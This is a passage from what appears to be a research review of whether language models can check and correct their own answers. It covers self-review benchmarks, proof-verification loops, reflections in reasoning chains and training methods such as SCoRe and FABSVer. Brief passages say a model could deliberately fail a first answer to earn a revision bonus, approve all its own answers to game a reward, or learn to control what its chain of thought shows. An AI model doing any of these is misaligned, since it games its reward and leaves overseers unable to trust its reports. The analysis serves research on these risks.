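But every kind of review missed more than 70 per cent of the errors. A fresh context removes the signs that the work is the model's own, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge. If a model has learned incorrectly that a library function sorts from highest to lowest, it will use the function wrongly and then approve the code, even in a new conversation. When GPT-5 judged its own LiveCodeBench programs in a separate prompt, it still approved 38 per cent of the incorrect ones.

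Song ran into the same limit while preparing the paper. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including figures in the abstract that contradicted the tables, but missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A later session that was assigned to check the references found those names.

A reviewer from another developer may not share a misunderstanding held by the model that wrote the output. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of judges from five model families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Judges from other developers are not necessarily independent, however. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

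## On which tasks does a second look help?

A second look helps most when a model can check its answer by a short, definite procedure. For their 2026 experiments, Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected review to help, because the answers are easy to check, the task takes long reasoning, or the model can weigh its first move against others. Their results therefore show where self-correction can work, but provide little evidence about the average task.

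Five models each took six benchmarks. On satisfiability puzzles and three word games, each model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer in a second call. On BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, it critiqued its answer in a second call and revised it in a third. In this version of Codenames, the model sees six words and gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to three of them and away from the other three. Each right guess scores a point and each wrong one loses a point. The table shows scores before and after review.

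| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (%) | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answers (%) | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
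| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Hangman (0 to 100) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Wordle (0 to 1) | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Codenames (−3 to 3) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

The last column shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on satisfiability, BBEH and Codenames, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the other tasks, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study. The benefit is clearest on satisfiability, where every model gained, four of them by 14 to 30 points, and review turned at most 2.1 per cent of all answers from right to wrong. Gains on the other tasks are smaller and less consistent, and some of the differences in the word games are probably noise. For example, Mistral kept almost every Wordle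 guess on review, so revision can't have caused its drop.

### A formula with three clauses

Take a satisfiability puzzle with three clauses, all of which must hold:

(A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C)

Suppose a model first answers that A is true and B and C are false. The first clause holds because A is true, and the third because B is false. The second fails because A is true and C is false. The check therefore shows both that the answer is wrong and that the repair must change A or C. Making A false would break the first clause, but making C true satisfies all three.

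Without a first attempt to work from, the solver has eight combinations to search, two of which are solutions. Stav and colleagues print a larger sample puzzle with 19 variables and 40 clauses, which has 524,288 combinations to search. Checking any one of them still only requires reading 40 short clauses.

The same procedure protects right answers if the model reads every clause accurately. Haiku, DeepSeek and the two Gemini models lost fewer than 1 per cent of their right answers, so they must have read the clauses almost perfectly or ignored most of their false alarms. In contrast, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid solution to graph colouring problems, which are about as easy to check.

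### Does ease of checking predict the gain?

BBEH consists of 23 different tasks, which allows a finer test. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and for how much reasoning it takes. They then compared the ratings with the average change in accuracy after review, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. These are some of the tasks:

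| Task | Verifiability | Reasoning | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (who lives where, from clues) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | 62 | 89 | +13.4 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Sarcasm | 18 | 22 | −3.4 |
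| Film recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

The correlation holds only loosely. The most verifiable task gained little, and the task that gained the most was one the judges thought hard to verify. Individually, only three of the five models showed a significant correlation with verifiability, and only two with reasoning. Tasks averaged about 40 questions, so the loss on film recommendation amounts to roughly eight answers across all five models.

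A bigger weakness is that language models supplied the ratings. The two judges ranked the tasks very similarly (0.86 for verifiability), but two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes about what is easy to verify. Stav and colleagues treat the analysis as only indicative.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured verifiability directly. They had 37 open-weight models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check solutions, then calculated how much more accurate the approved solutions were than the full set. Satisfiability, sudoku and school mathematics gained more from this filtering than science, social science and everyday knowledge, which is roughly the order the judges' ratings of verifiability would suggest.

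But most of that benefit occurred when the two models came from different families. When a model judged its own solutions, filtering added little on any task, including satisfiability. The results therefore support verifiability as a predictor of how much *some* checker can help, but much less as a predictor of how much self-checking can. Different instructions may explain part of the conflict with Stav and colleagues. Their review prompt told the model to go through the formula clause by clause, and in Blocksworld, too, a systematic checking prompt worked far better than a general request to reason.

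### A short first answer, then room to think

The BBEH gains may also come from a difference between the prompts. The first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for the exact string, number or letter, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompt contained no new information about the task. But a model that answers a zebra puzzle almost at once, and may reason at length only when reviewing its answer, has not given its best first answer, so the comparison is unfair by the standard of Kamoi and colleagues.

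This would also explain why gains were larger on tasks that take more reasoning, and why Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before it answers anyway, gained only 1.4 and 1.1 points on the two parts of BBEH. It can't explain the gains on Humanity's Last Exam, where the first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, though random changes alone could have raised most of those scores.

The satisfiability prompts are fairer but still differ slightly. The first asked the model to analyse the formula and satisfy every clause, but only the second told it to check the clauses one by one. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have produced some of the gain in a single call. In Wordle and Hangman, the review prompt also presented the model's guess as another player's, which may have made the model more critical of it.

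### Revise, or try again?

The satisfiability result shows that a model can improve its own answers unaided, but Stav and colleagues did not test whether a fresh attempt with the same compute would have done as well. Their figures allow a rough estimate. If a model solves a share *a* of the puzzles, makes a second, independent attempt at each, and has a perfect checker to pick the better answer, it would solve at most 1 − (1 − *a*)² of them. In practice it would solve fewer, because the puzzles it fails once are mostly the harder ones. For Mistral this ceiling is 57 per cent, and revision reached 65.0. For Haiku, DeepSeek and Flash Lite the ceilings are 94, 95 and 85 per cent, and revision reached 93.6, 92.7 and 82.9. Measured by number of calls, revising did about as well on satisfiability as a second attempt could in the best case. The review may have used many more tokens than the first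 answer, but Stav and colleagues don't report token counts.

The outlook is worse for BBEH-type puzzles. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared revision with voting at an equal computation budget. Their method has the model revise each of four independent solutions until it reproduces the text unchanged, uses the remaining computation to generate new solutions, and then takes a vote. With their main model, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the method tied with plain majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost on the other two by up to 7.3 points.

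Bilal and colleagues also tested LiveBench puzzles of three kinds on which Stav and colleagues saw clear gains in BBEH (webs of lies, zebra puzzles and spatial reasoning). Voting did better with all five models, by up to 20.4 points. These models were much smaller than those Stav and colleagues used, and may simply be bad at revising. But their first attempts were full solutions, which fits the suspicion that the BBEH gains came largely from the short first answers.

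*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that voting worked better than repeated revision on 30 competition problems. In the same study, the request "Please re-answer" did better than a prompt to improve on the problems found. Revision looks much stronger when the model gets new information. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), four models repaired Python programs using error messages. Three did at least as well as with five independent attempts, and all four used fewer tokens.

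### Proofs checked by their own author

A mathematical proof is easier to check than an essay but harder to check than a solution to a satisfiability puzzle. Each step either follows or doesn't, so a reader can check the proof without having found it. But a proof in ordinary language leaves out steps, and the reader has to judge whether the gaps can be filled.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied self-correction to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for school students. One model played every part, with web search, code and other tools switched off:

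1. The model writes a solution, under a prompt that puts rigour above reaching an answer.
2. It reviews the solution and improves it.
3. Under a separate prompt, it acts as an examiner, goes through the proof step by step and lists errors and gaps without trying to fix them.
4. It may then go over this list and delete complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. It revises the proof, and the loop returns to the third step.
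6. The program accepts a proof only if it passes the examination five times, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

Repeating an unreliable check can make up for its errors. If a single check misses a fatal flaw 30 per cent of the time, five independent checks would all miss it about 0.2 per cent of the time. The checks are not really independent, though, because the same model makes them all and may miss the same flaw each time.

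The loop solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had earlier let each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its own best, and the scores were 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 per cent. This is a stronger baseline than a single answer, but it is not an equal-cost comparison, since Huang and Yang ran their loop as often as it took. (In the first experiments they also gave Gemini hints on two problems, such as to use induction, and later solved both without hints.)

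Some of the gain came from extra thinking time, which is useful but isn't error correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft, so the second step let it finish work that the limit had cut short.

MathArena provided better evidence by running Huang and Yang's published code on a later contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7 per cent alone and 94.5 per cent in the loop. The higher score would have placed it third among 434 human contestants.

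Google DeepMind built a similar loop called Aletheia, in which a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all based on Gemini, work in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that without tools it scored 93 per cent on 30 olympiad-level problems, graded by human experts. The underlying system, Gemini Deep Think, scored lower with a similar amount of computation or even more. The researchers couldn't control Aletheia's computation exactly, but this result in favour of revision comes closest to the fair comparison that most studies of self-correction lack.

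There are two suggested explanations for why a separate check finds flaws that the model missed while writing. Training may reward the model for bluffing, or its long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion seem well supported. The second explanation would fit the finding that models judge work more leniently when it appears in their own turn.

Aletheia can also decline to answer. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60 per cent of the problems, and over 82 per cent of those solutions were correct. A mathematician who has to read the output may find this selectivity more useful than a higher total score.

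The verifier did much worse on open problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran Aletheia in December 2025 on 700 questions from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia approved 212 of its own answers. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137, or 68.5 per cent, fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Only 13 settled the intended question, some by finding a solution already in print.

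This could happen even if the verifier was no worse than on the olympiad problems. If every answer it rejected was wrong, it approved a wrong proof on 137 of the roughly 625 problems the system had failed to solve, or 22 per cent. At the same rate, in a contest where the system solves 90 of 100 problems, the verifier would approve 90 right proofs and about 2 wrong ones, so 98 per cent of the proofs it approved would be correct. Self-approval is much weaker evidence of correctness on problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are the ones people most want checked. Longer proofs are probably also harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) identifies subtle gaps in long proofs as a critical weakness of systems that evaluate their own work in ordinary language.

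### Proofs checked by a program

Many of the best-known AI results in mathematics from 2026 relied on a proof checker such as Lean to decide whether the proof was correct, so they are not evidence about self-correction. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents one of the first of these results. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, wrote the proof in Lean's formal language, and it passed Lean's check. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote an informal proof of a result in plasma physics, and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines for Lean to check.

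The distinction is easy to miss in systems that accumulate established facts. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two recent ones, Danus and Ansatz, add a claim to their store once a language model has reviewed it. An error the reviewer misses then becomes a premise for later work, whereas Lean would reject it.

Formal checking also has limits. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, which restricts what a formal proof can build on. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended question, so it would have passed the 50 answers that correctly solved misread versions of Erdős problems.

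### Recall and taste

Other tasks, by contrast, offer nothing to check an answer against. Lu and colleagues attribute the small gains on knowledge questions to this, because confirming a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. Song and colleagues' trivia results and Liu and colleagues' CommonSenseQA results fit this pattern.

Review did not improve judgements of taste either. In the study by Tao and colleagues, models' estimates of film ratings got worse on review. In BBEH, scores fell by a few points on the sarcasm, sport and film recommendation tasks, and barely changed on choosing the funniest cartoon caption. On these tasks, too, the first answer was short and the revision had room for reasoning, but the extra reasoning that may have raised scores on the zebra puzzles did not help.

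Revision can become indiscriminate when a task has no firm standard, as in Codenames. One board in the study by Stav and colleagues has the targets "singer", "tattoo" and "long", and the decoys "whiteboard", "rope" and "sole". A model can make a case for almost any clue, but whether the clue works depends on what comes to the guesser's mind. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7 per cent of turns, and its score fell by a tenth. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 per cent of its clues and scored slightly higher, so frequent changes were not harmful in themselves. But a model that replaces nearly every clue isn't telling its good ones from its bad ones, and Haiku's replacements happened to be slightly worse.

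## Do the visible second thoughts of reasoning models correct their mistakes?

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me double-check" without being prompted. Phrases like these got ordinary models to correct planted errors, but reasoning models usually go on to arrive at the answer they already had. Corrections are rare, though the usual way of counting them understates how much they matter.

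### Several answers in one chain of thought

A long chain of thought usually reaches an answer well before it ends. Suppose a problem asks for the last three digits of a number. The model works out that the number is 123,456, so its first candidate answer is 456. It then recalculates a different way and gets 456 again, which is its second candidate. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) call the text between two successive candidates a reflection.

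To find the candidates, they gave a language model the problem and the numbered lines of the chain, and had it list every line that stated an answer or was one trivial step away from one. The model did not have to solve the problem. A program then compared each candidate with the known correct answer. People checked 426 candidates from 100 chains and accepted 94 per cent.

A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. The remaining reflections either change a right answer to a wrong one or replace one wrong answer with another.

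Kang and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 reasoning chains from each. Over 90 per cent of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually under 2 per cent corrected one. Reflections made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate answers.

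### What a 2 per cent correction rate means

The share of reflections that correct a mistake can understate how often a model fixes its mistakes, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Suppose a model writes 100 chains, each with a first answer and four reflections. The first answer is right in 80 chains, and the model corrects 4 of the other 20. Only 1 per cent of its 400 reflections correct a mistake, but it has fixed 20 per cent of its wrong first answers.

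Qwen3 8B's measured accuracy rose from 81.2 per cent at its first candidate answer to 84.7 per cent at the end, so reflection reduced its errors by 19 per cent. For the other seven models, the reduction was between 7 and 17 per cent.

Reflection also did little harm. Accuracy rose in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, and fell in 3. That is a better record than most prompted reviews have, perhaps because nothing in the context implies that the first answer was wrong.

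Some of the gain may come from the way Kang and colleagues extracted the candidates. If the extractor records an unfinished result as an answer, the first candidate counts as wrong and the model seems to correct it later. The gains were largest on Olympiad Bench (3.4 to 8.6 points), where answers can take many forms. They were smallest on the 2024 AIME (between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 2.1), an American school competition whose answers are all whole numbers.

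A second experiment suggests that much of the gain is real, at least for Qwen3 8B. When a small detector stopped the model at its first candidate answer, the model used 29.9 per cent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent. Errors rose by about a quarter, though the detector's mistakes may account for some of the increase.

The models also reflected on problems that did not need it. Qwen3 8B produced an average of 6.9 candidate answers per reasoning chain on MATH-500, where 92 per cent of its first candidates were right, but 3.7 on the much harder 2025 AIME.

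### Reflections as training material

Training on chains full of reflections makes models more accurate, which is odd if reflections correct so few errors. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the chains off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each set, using the same number of training tokens every time.

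Training on the longest version of chains written by Qwen3 8B gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest, even though the longer chains covered only about half as many problems. Better first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflections for 0.3. With chains written by DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflections contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which improves its first attempt at new problems.

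These chains mostly repeated a right answer, so they could hardly have taught correction. The researchers therefore built another set from about 6,000 problems and varied the share of chains containing a correction from 0 to 100 per cent. Training on more corrections did not make the models better at correcting. The probability that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0 and 5.9 per cent for Llama and between 3.6 and 4.6 per cent for Qwen, with no upward trend.

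Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it. First candidates became 7.7 and 4.6 points more accurate, while the contribution of reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. (Reinforcement learning that rewards correction itself is a different matter.)

### Changes of method

Much of the excitement about reasoning models concerned "aha moments", in which a model drops a failing approach and finds a better one. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million reasoning chains. They counted a shift only if the chain contained a cue such as "wait" and then a real revision, such as giving up on completing the square and factoring the equation instead. GPT-4o judged whether each chain met this definition. Most of the chains came from Qwen 2.5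 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords or the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour.

Shifts occurred in 6.31 per cent of the chains. For the smallest model, more than four fifths of the shifts were in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. The overall comparison for that model, 2.57 per cent accuracy with a shift against 16.44 per cent without, is therefore misleading. On mathematics, its accuracy was 14.4 per cent with a shift and 32.7 per cent without. On crosswords, accuracy was higher with a shift, at 20.1 per cent against 9.6, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the clue and the temperature.

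In mathematics, chains with a shift were still about 8 points less accurate than other attempts at the same problem. This does not establish that shifting lowers accuracy, because a model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. These chains could then be less accurate even if every shift improved the odds of a correct answer. A fair test would continue the same chain with and without the shift.

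The mathematics prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens, which left little room for second thoughts. Under matching prompts, DeepSeek-R1 solved MATH-500 problems in 54 per cent of the chains without a shift and 20 per cent of those with one. In the study by Kang and colleagues, a later version of R1 scored 98.4 per cent on the same problems, using about 2,200 tokens before its first candidate answer and another 2,200 afterwards. The token limit probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, so the R1 result is weak evidence of how the model reflects in normal use.

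### A forced second pass

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made models reconsider. After a first pass, they queried the model again with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, but crosswords gained only half a point. The table applies the break-even rule to the mathematics results. The first four numeric columns are percentages, and the last four columns are calculated from the published accuracies and counts.

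| Model | First pass | Second pass | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32.2 | 40.6 | 77 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.1 | 61.1 | 83 | 34 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 40.0 | 63 | 22 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The smallest model was about as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama's accuracy fell by more than 4 points, which contradicts the paper's claim that forced reconsideration reliably improves accuracy.

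The second pass improved the accuracy of both Qwen models, whereas answering afresh would have left it unchanged on average. But the second pass also gave each model more tokens, and the first attempt may have run out of them. A single attempt with twice as many tokens might have done just as well, as might a majority vote, which needs at least three samples. Although d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had eight samples for each problem, they compared the second pass with the first and not with a vote. Their result is therefore evidence that a second pass can help, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

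One proposal is to force a second pass only when the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its token probabilities. This worked for the smallest model with three different wordings of the request. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, uncertainty was not clearly related to success on the second pass, and for Llama, the second pass was less successful when uncertainty was greater.

### The same kind of mistake again

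Many practical tasks, unlike mathematics problems, have many acceptable answers. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of trick questions. In one existing question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needs a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and it must not copy or closely resemble a question already in the test. Three judge models marked each question, which failed if any of them objected.

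The program identified the failed questions for the model, which counts as external feedback. The model then explained the failures, wrote itself advice and tried those questions again, and its score rose from 23.0 to 44.1 per cent. The score could not fall, because the model could not revise its answers to the questions that had passed.

When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4 per cent of the time. A few kinds of failure, such as slightly altered versions of existing questions, were very common, so 74.7 per cent would have matched even if the second failures had been random draws from the same mix. The models therefore repeated their mistakes about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The judges agreed only moderately with human markers, so some of the failures are debatable.

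The other comparisons suggest that much of the improvement came from trying again. Asking models to replace the failed questions, without giving advice, worked as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Reasoning models had no advantage. According to the published results for each model, the five reasoning models and the three others gained the same average as groups, about 21.6 points.

In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads. It wrongly wrote that the riddle was not part of the test, and after the failure it chose the riddle again with the same justification. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the original test questions when asked, so o4-mini presumably had the information it needed to check its choice but didn't use it.

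### Corrections that the counts miss

Counting reflections only from the first candidate answer onwards leaves out every correction the model made before it. If a model makes an error in the third line and fixes it before reaching an answer, the count includes no correction, and the answer is treated as a good first candidate. This could also explain part of the training results, since better checking before the first candidate would appear as better first candidates.

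There is some evidence that correction is more common at that stage. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, inserted a prompt into Qwen3 8B's reasoning chains to signal that they contained an early error. The model corrected the error 67.1 per cent of the time when it was still on its first solution, but less than 5 per cent of the time during later solutions, when it mostly changed the wording and continued with the faulty reasoning. These corrections followed a hint, so they do not show how often the model would have noticed the error by itself. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a little evidence on noticing. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could often name the first wrong step in simple arithmetic and equations, but the researchers had planted the error and asked the model to find it.

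On the 2025 AIME, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B went from a right first answer to a wrong later solution more often than from a wrong first answer to a right later solution. Kang and colleagues, however, found that the same model gained 2.9 points on the same problems after its first solution. The two groups may have measured different things, because a model can write a faulty second solution and still return to its first answer at the end.

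Confirming an answer can also be useful if it makes the answer more trustworthy. As with any self-verification, this requires the model to confirm right answers more often than wrong ones. The figure of over 90 per cent counts confirmations of right and wrong answers together, so it cannot show whether the models confirm right answers more often.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do more of their checking without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better before further training. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further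 evidence of the link with perplexity.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may also be able to check an answer that way, and the visible text would then show less checking than the model does. OpenAI measured unwritten reasoning in general but did not measure checking separately, so the size of this effect is unknown. The same study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what appears in their chain of thought, which is another reason not to treat the written reflections as a complete record.

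## Can training teach a model to check and correct itself?

Training can make a model better at judging and revising its own answers, but the methods that work best rely on external feedback during training. A program compares each answer with the known correct one, runs tests on the model's code, or uses a separate checker that learned from human experts. After training, the model reviews its answers without this help. The success of these methods therefore shows that a model can learn the skill, but not that it could have learned it by reflection alone or that models without such training have it.

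The feedback used to train a model to revise its answers could instead have trained it to answer correctly the first time. A model trained to revise should therefore beat both the untrained model and one given the same amount of training on solving problems.

### Why imitation is not enough

The obvious method is to fine-tune a model on examples of successful corrections. This shrank the blind spot for planted errors in Tsui's experiment, but the models that Kang and colleagues trained got no better at correcting themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of this fine-tuning with their own method, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics and tested it on MATH-500. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

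| Training | First answer right | Right after revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
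| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitation failed partly because the examples contained the original model's errors, while the trained model made different ones. As training on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. The same happened with code. Training on pairs raised a model's success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent, but when the model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 per cent.

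The other problem is that models easily learn to leave their answers unchanged. The fine-tuned models often made no edits. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch of errors, because the model trains on its own current answers, but it led to the same behaviour. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting its first answer or by getting it right the first time and repeating it, and the models learned to repeat it.

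### How SCoRe rewards a correction

SCoRe trains in two stages to make repetition less attractive:

1. The model earns a reward only if its second answer matches the known correct one. A penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so it has to earn the reward by revising.
2. The model earns a reward for each right answer, plus a bonus for progress between them.

The first and second answers receive scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, which are 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bonus is α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the second answer's total reward is 3 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, 0 if both answers are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

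On MATH-500, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the bonus and 2.6 without it. Skipping the first stage of training cut the gain to 2.2. A model could exploit the bonus by failing on purpose the first time, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. There is no sign of this on MATH-500, where 60.0 per cent of first answers were right both with and without the bonus.

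Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement, the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points and the untrained model's loss of 11.2. Of this, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The share of right answers kept rose from 70 to 98 per cent, and the share of wrong answers repaired rose from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Part of the untrained model's loss was due to the review prompt, which suggested that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question". With the *Self-Refine* prompts, the same model lost just 1 point.

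SCoRe reached a final accuracy of 64.4%, against 61.8% for the model that learned from single answers, but used twice as many calls. The difference of 2.6 points is small, at 13 problems out of 500. Revision looks more useful when combined with voting. A majority vote among 16 solutions, each revised once, raised accuracy by 10.5 points, while a vote among 32 independent solutions raised it by 7.4.

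### Does practice at answering teach judgement?

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the final answer. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *FABSVer* that three Qwen2.5 models trained this way judged their own solutions correctly 26.8, 35.8 and 46.6 per cent of the time, in order of model size, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

These figures are only three to five percentage points better than the model would have scored by approving every answer it wrote. Its verdicts would then have been right as often as its answers, which were correct 24.0, 32.5 and 41.7 per cent of the time.

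FABSVer has the model write its solution and its verdict in one go, and rewards the combination:

| Answer | Verdict on it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The share of correct verdicts rose to 79.8 per cent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 77.0 for 3 billion and 73.7 for 7 billion. But these models still failed most of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored 73.4, 66.1 and 55.9 per cent. The models beat that baseline by about 6, 11 and 18 points, so their advantage grows with size even though the published scores fall.

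The reward also favours approval. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. Approving it gives an average reward of *p*, and rejecting it gives 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). Approval gives the higher average reward whenever *p* is above one third, so a model that maximises this reward will approve many answers that are more likely wrong than right.

Early in training, the models approved nearly all of their own answers. Their verdicts became more accurate only because their answers did, which Pan and colleagues call free-riding. The models began to identify their errors when their answers were improving more slowly and approving everything no longer increased their reward.

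### Training only the verdict

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and rewarded models only for correctly judging their own answers. Their Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered each of about 17,000 problems eight times, and a program marked the answers against the known ones. The program discarded malformed answers and problems that the model never solved. From the rest, it built batches that covered many problems and had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved every answer would earn only half the reward. The model then judged these answers and learned from whether its verdicts were right. The program collected new answers throughout training, so the model always practised on its current mistakes.

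The table compares this with the usual training on answers, with both run for 1,000 steps. Accuracy and length are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last three columns give the percentage of correct verdicts on another model's solutions.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to answer | Tokens, trained to judge | Verdicts, before training | Verdicts, trained to answer | Verdicts, trained to judge |
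|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
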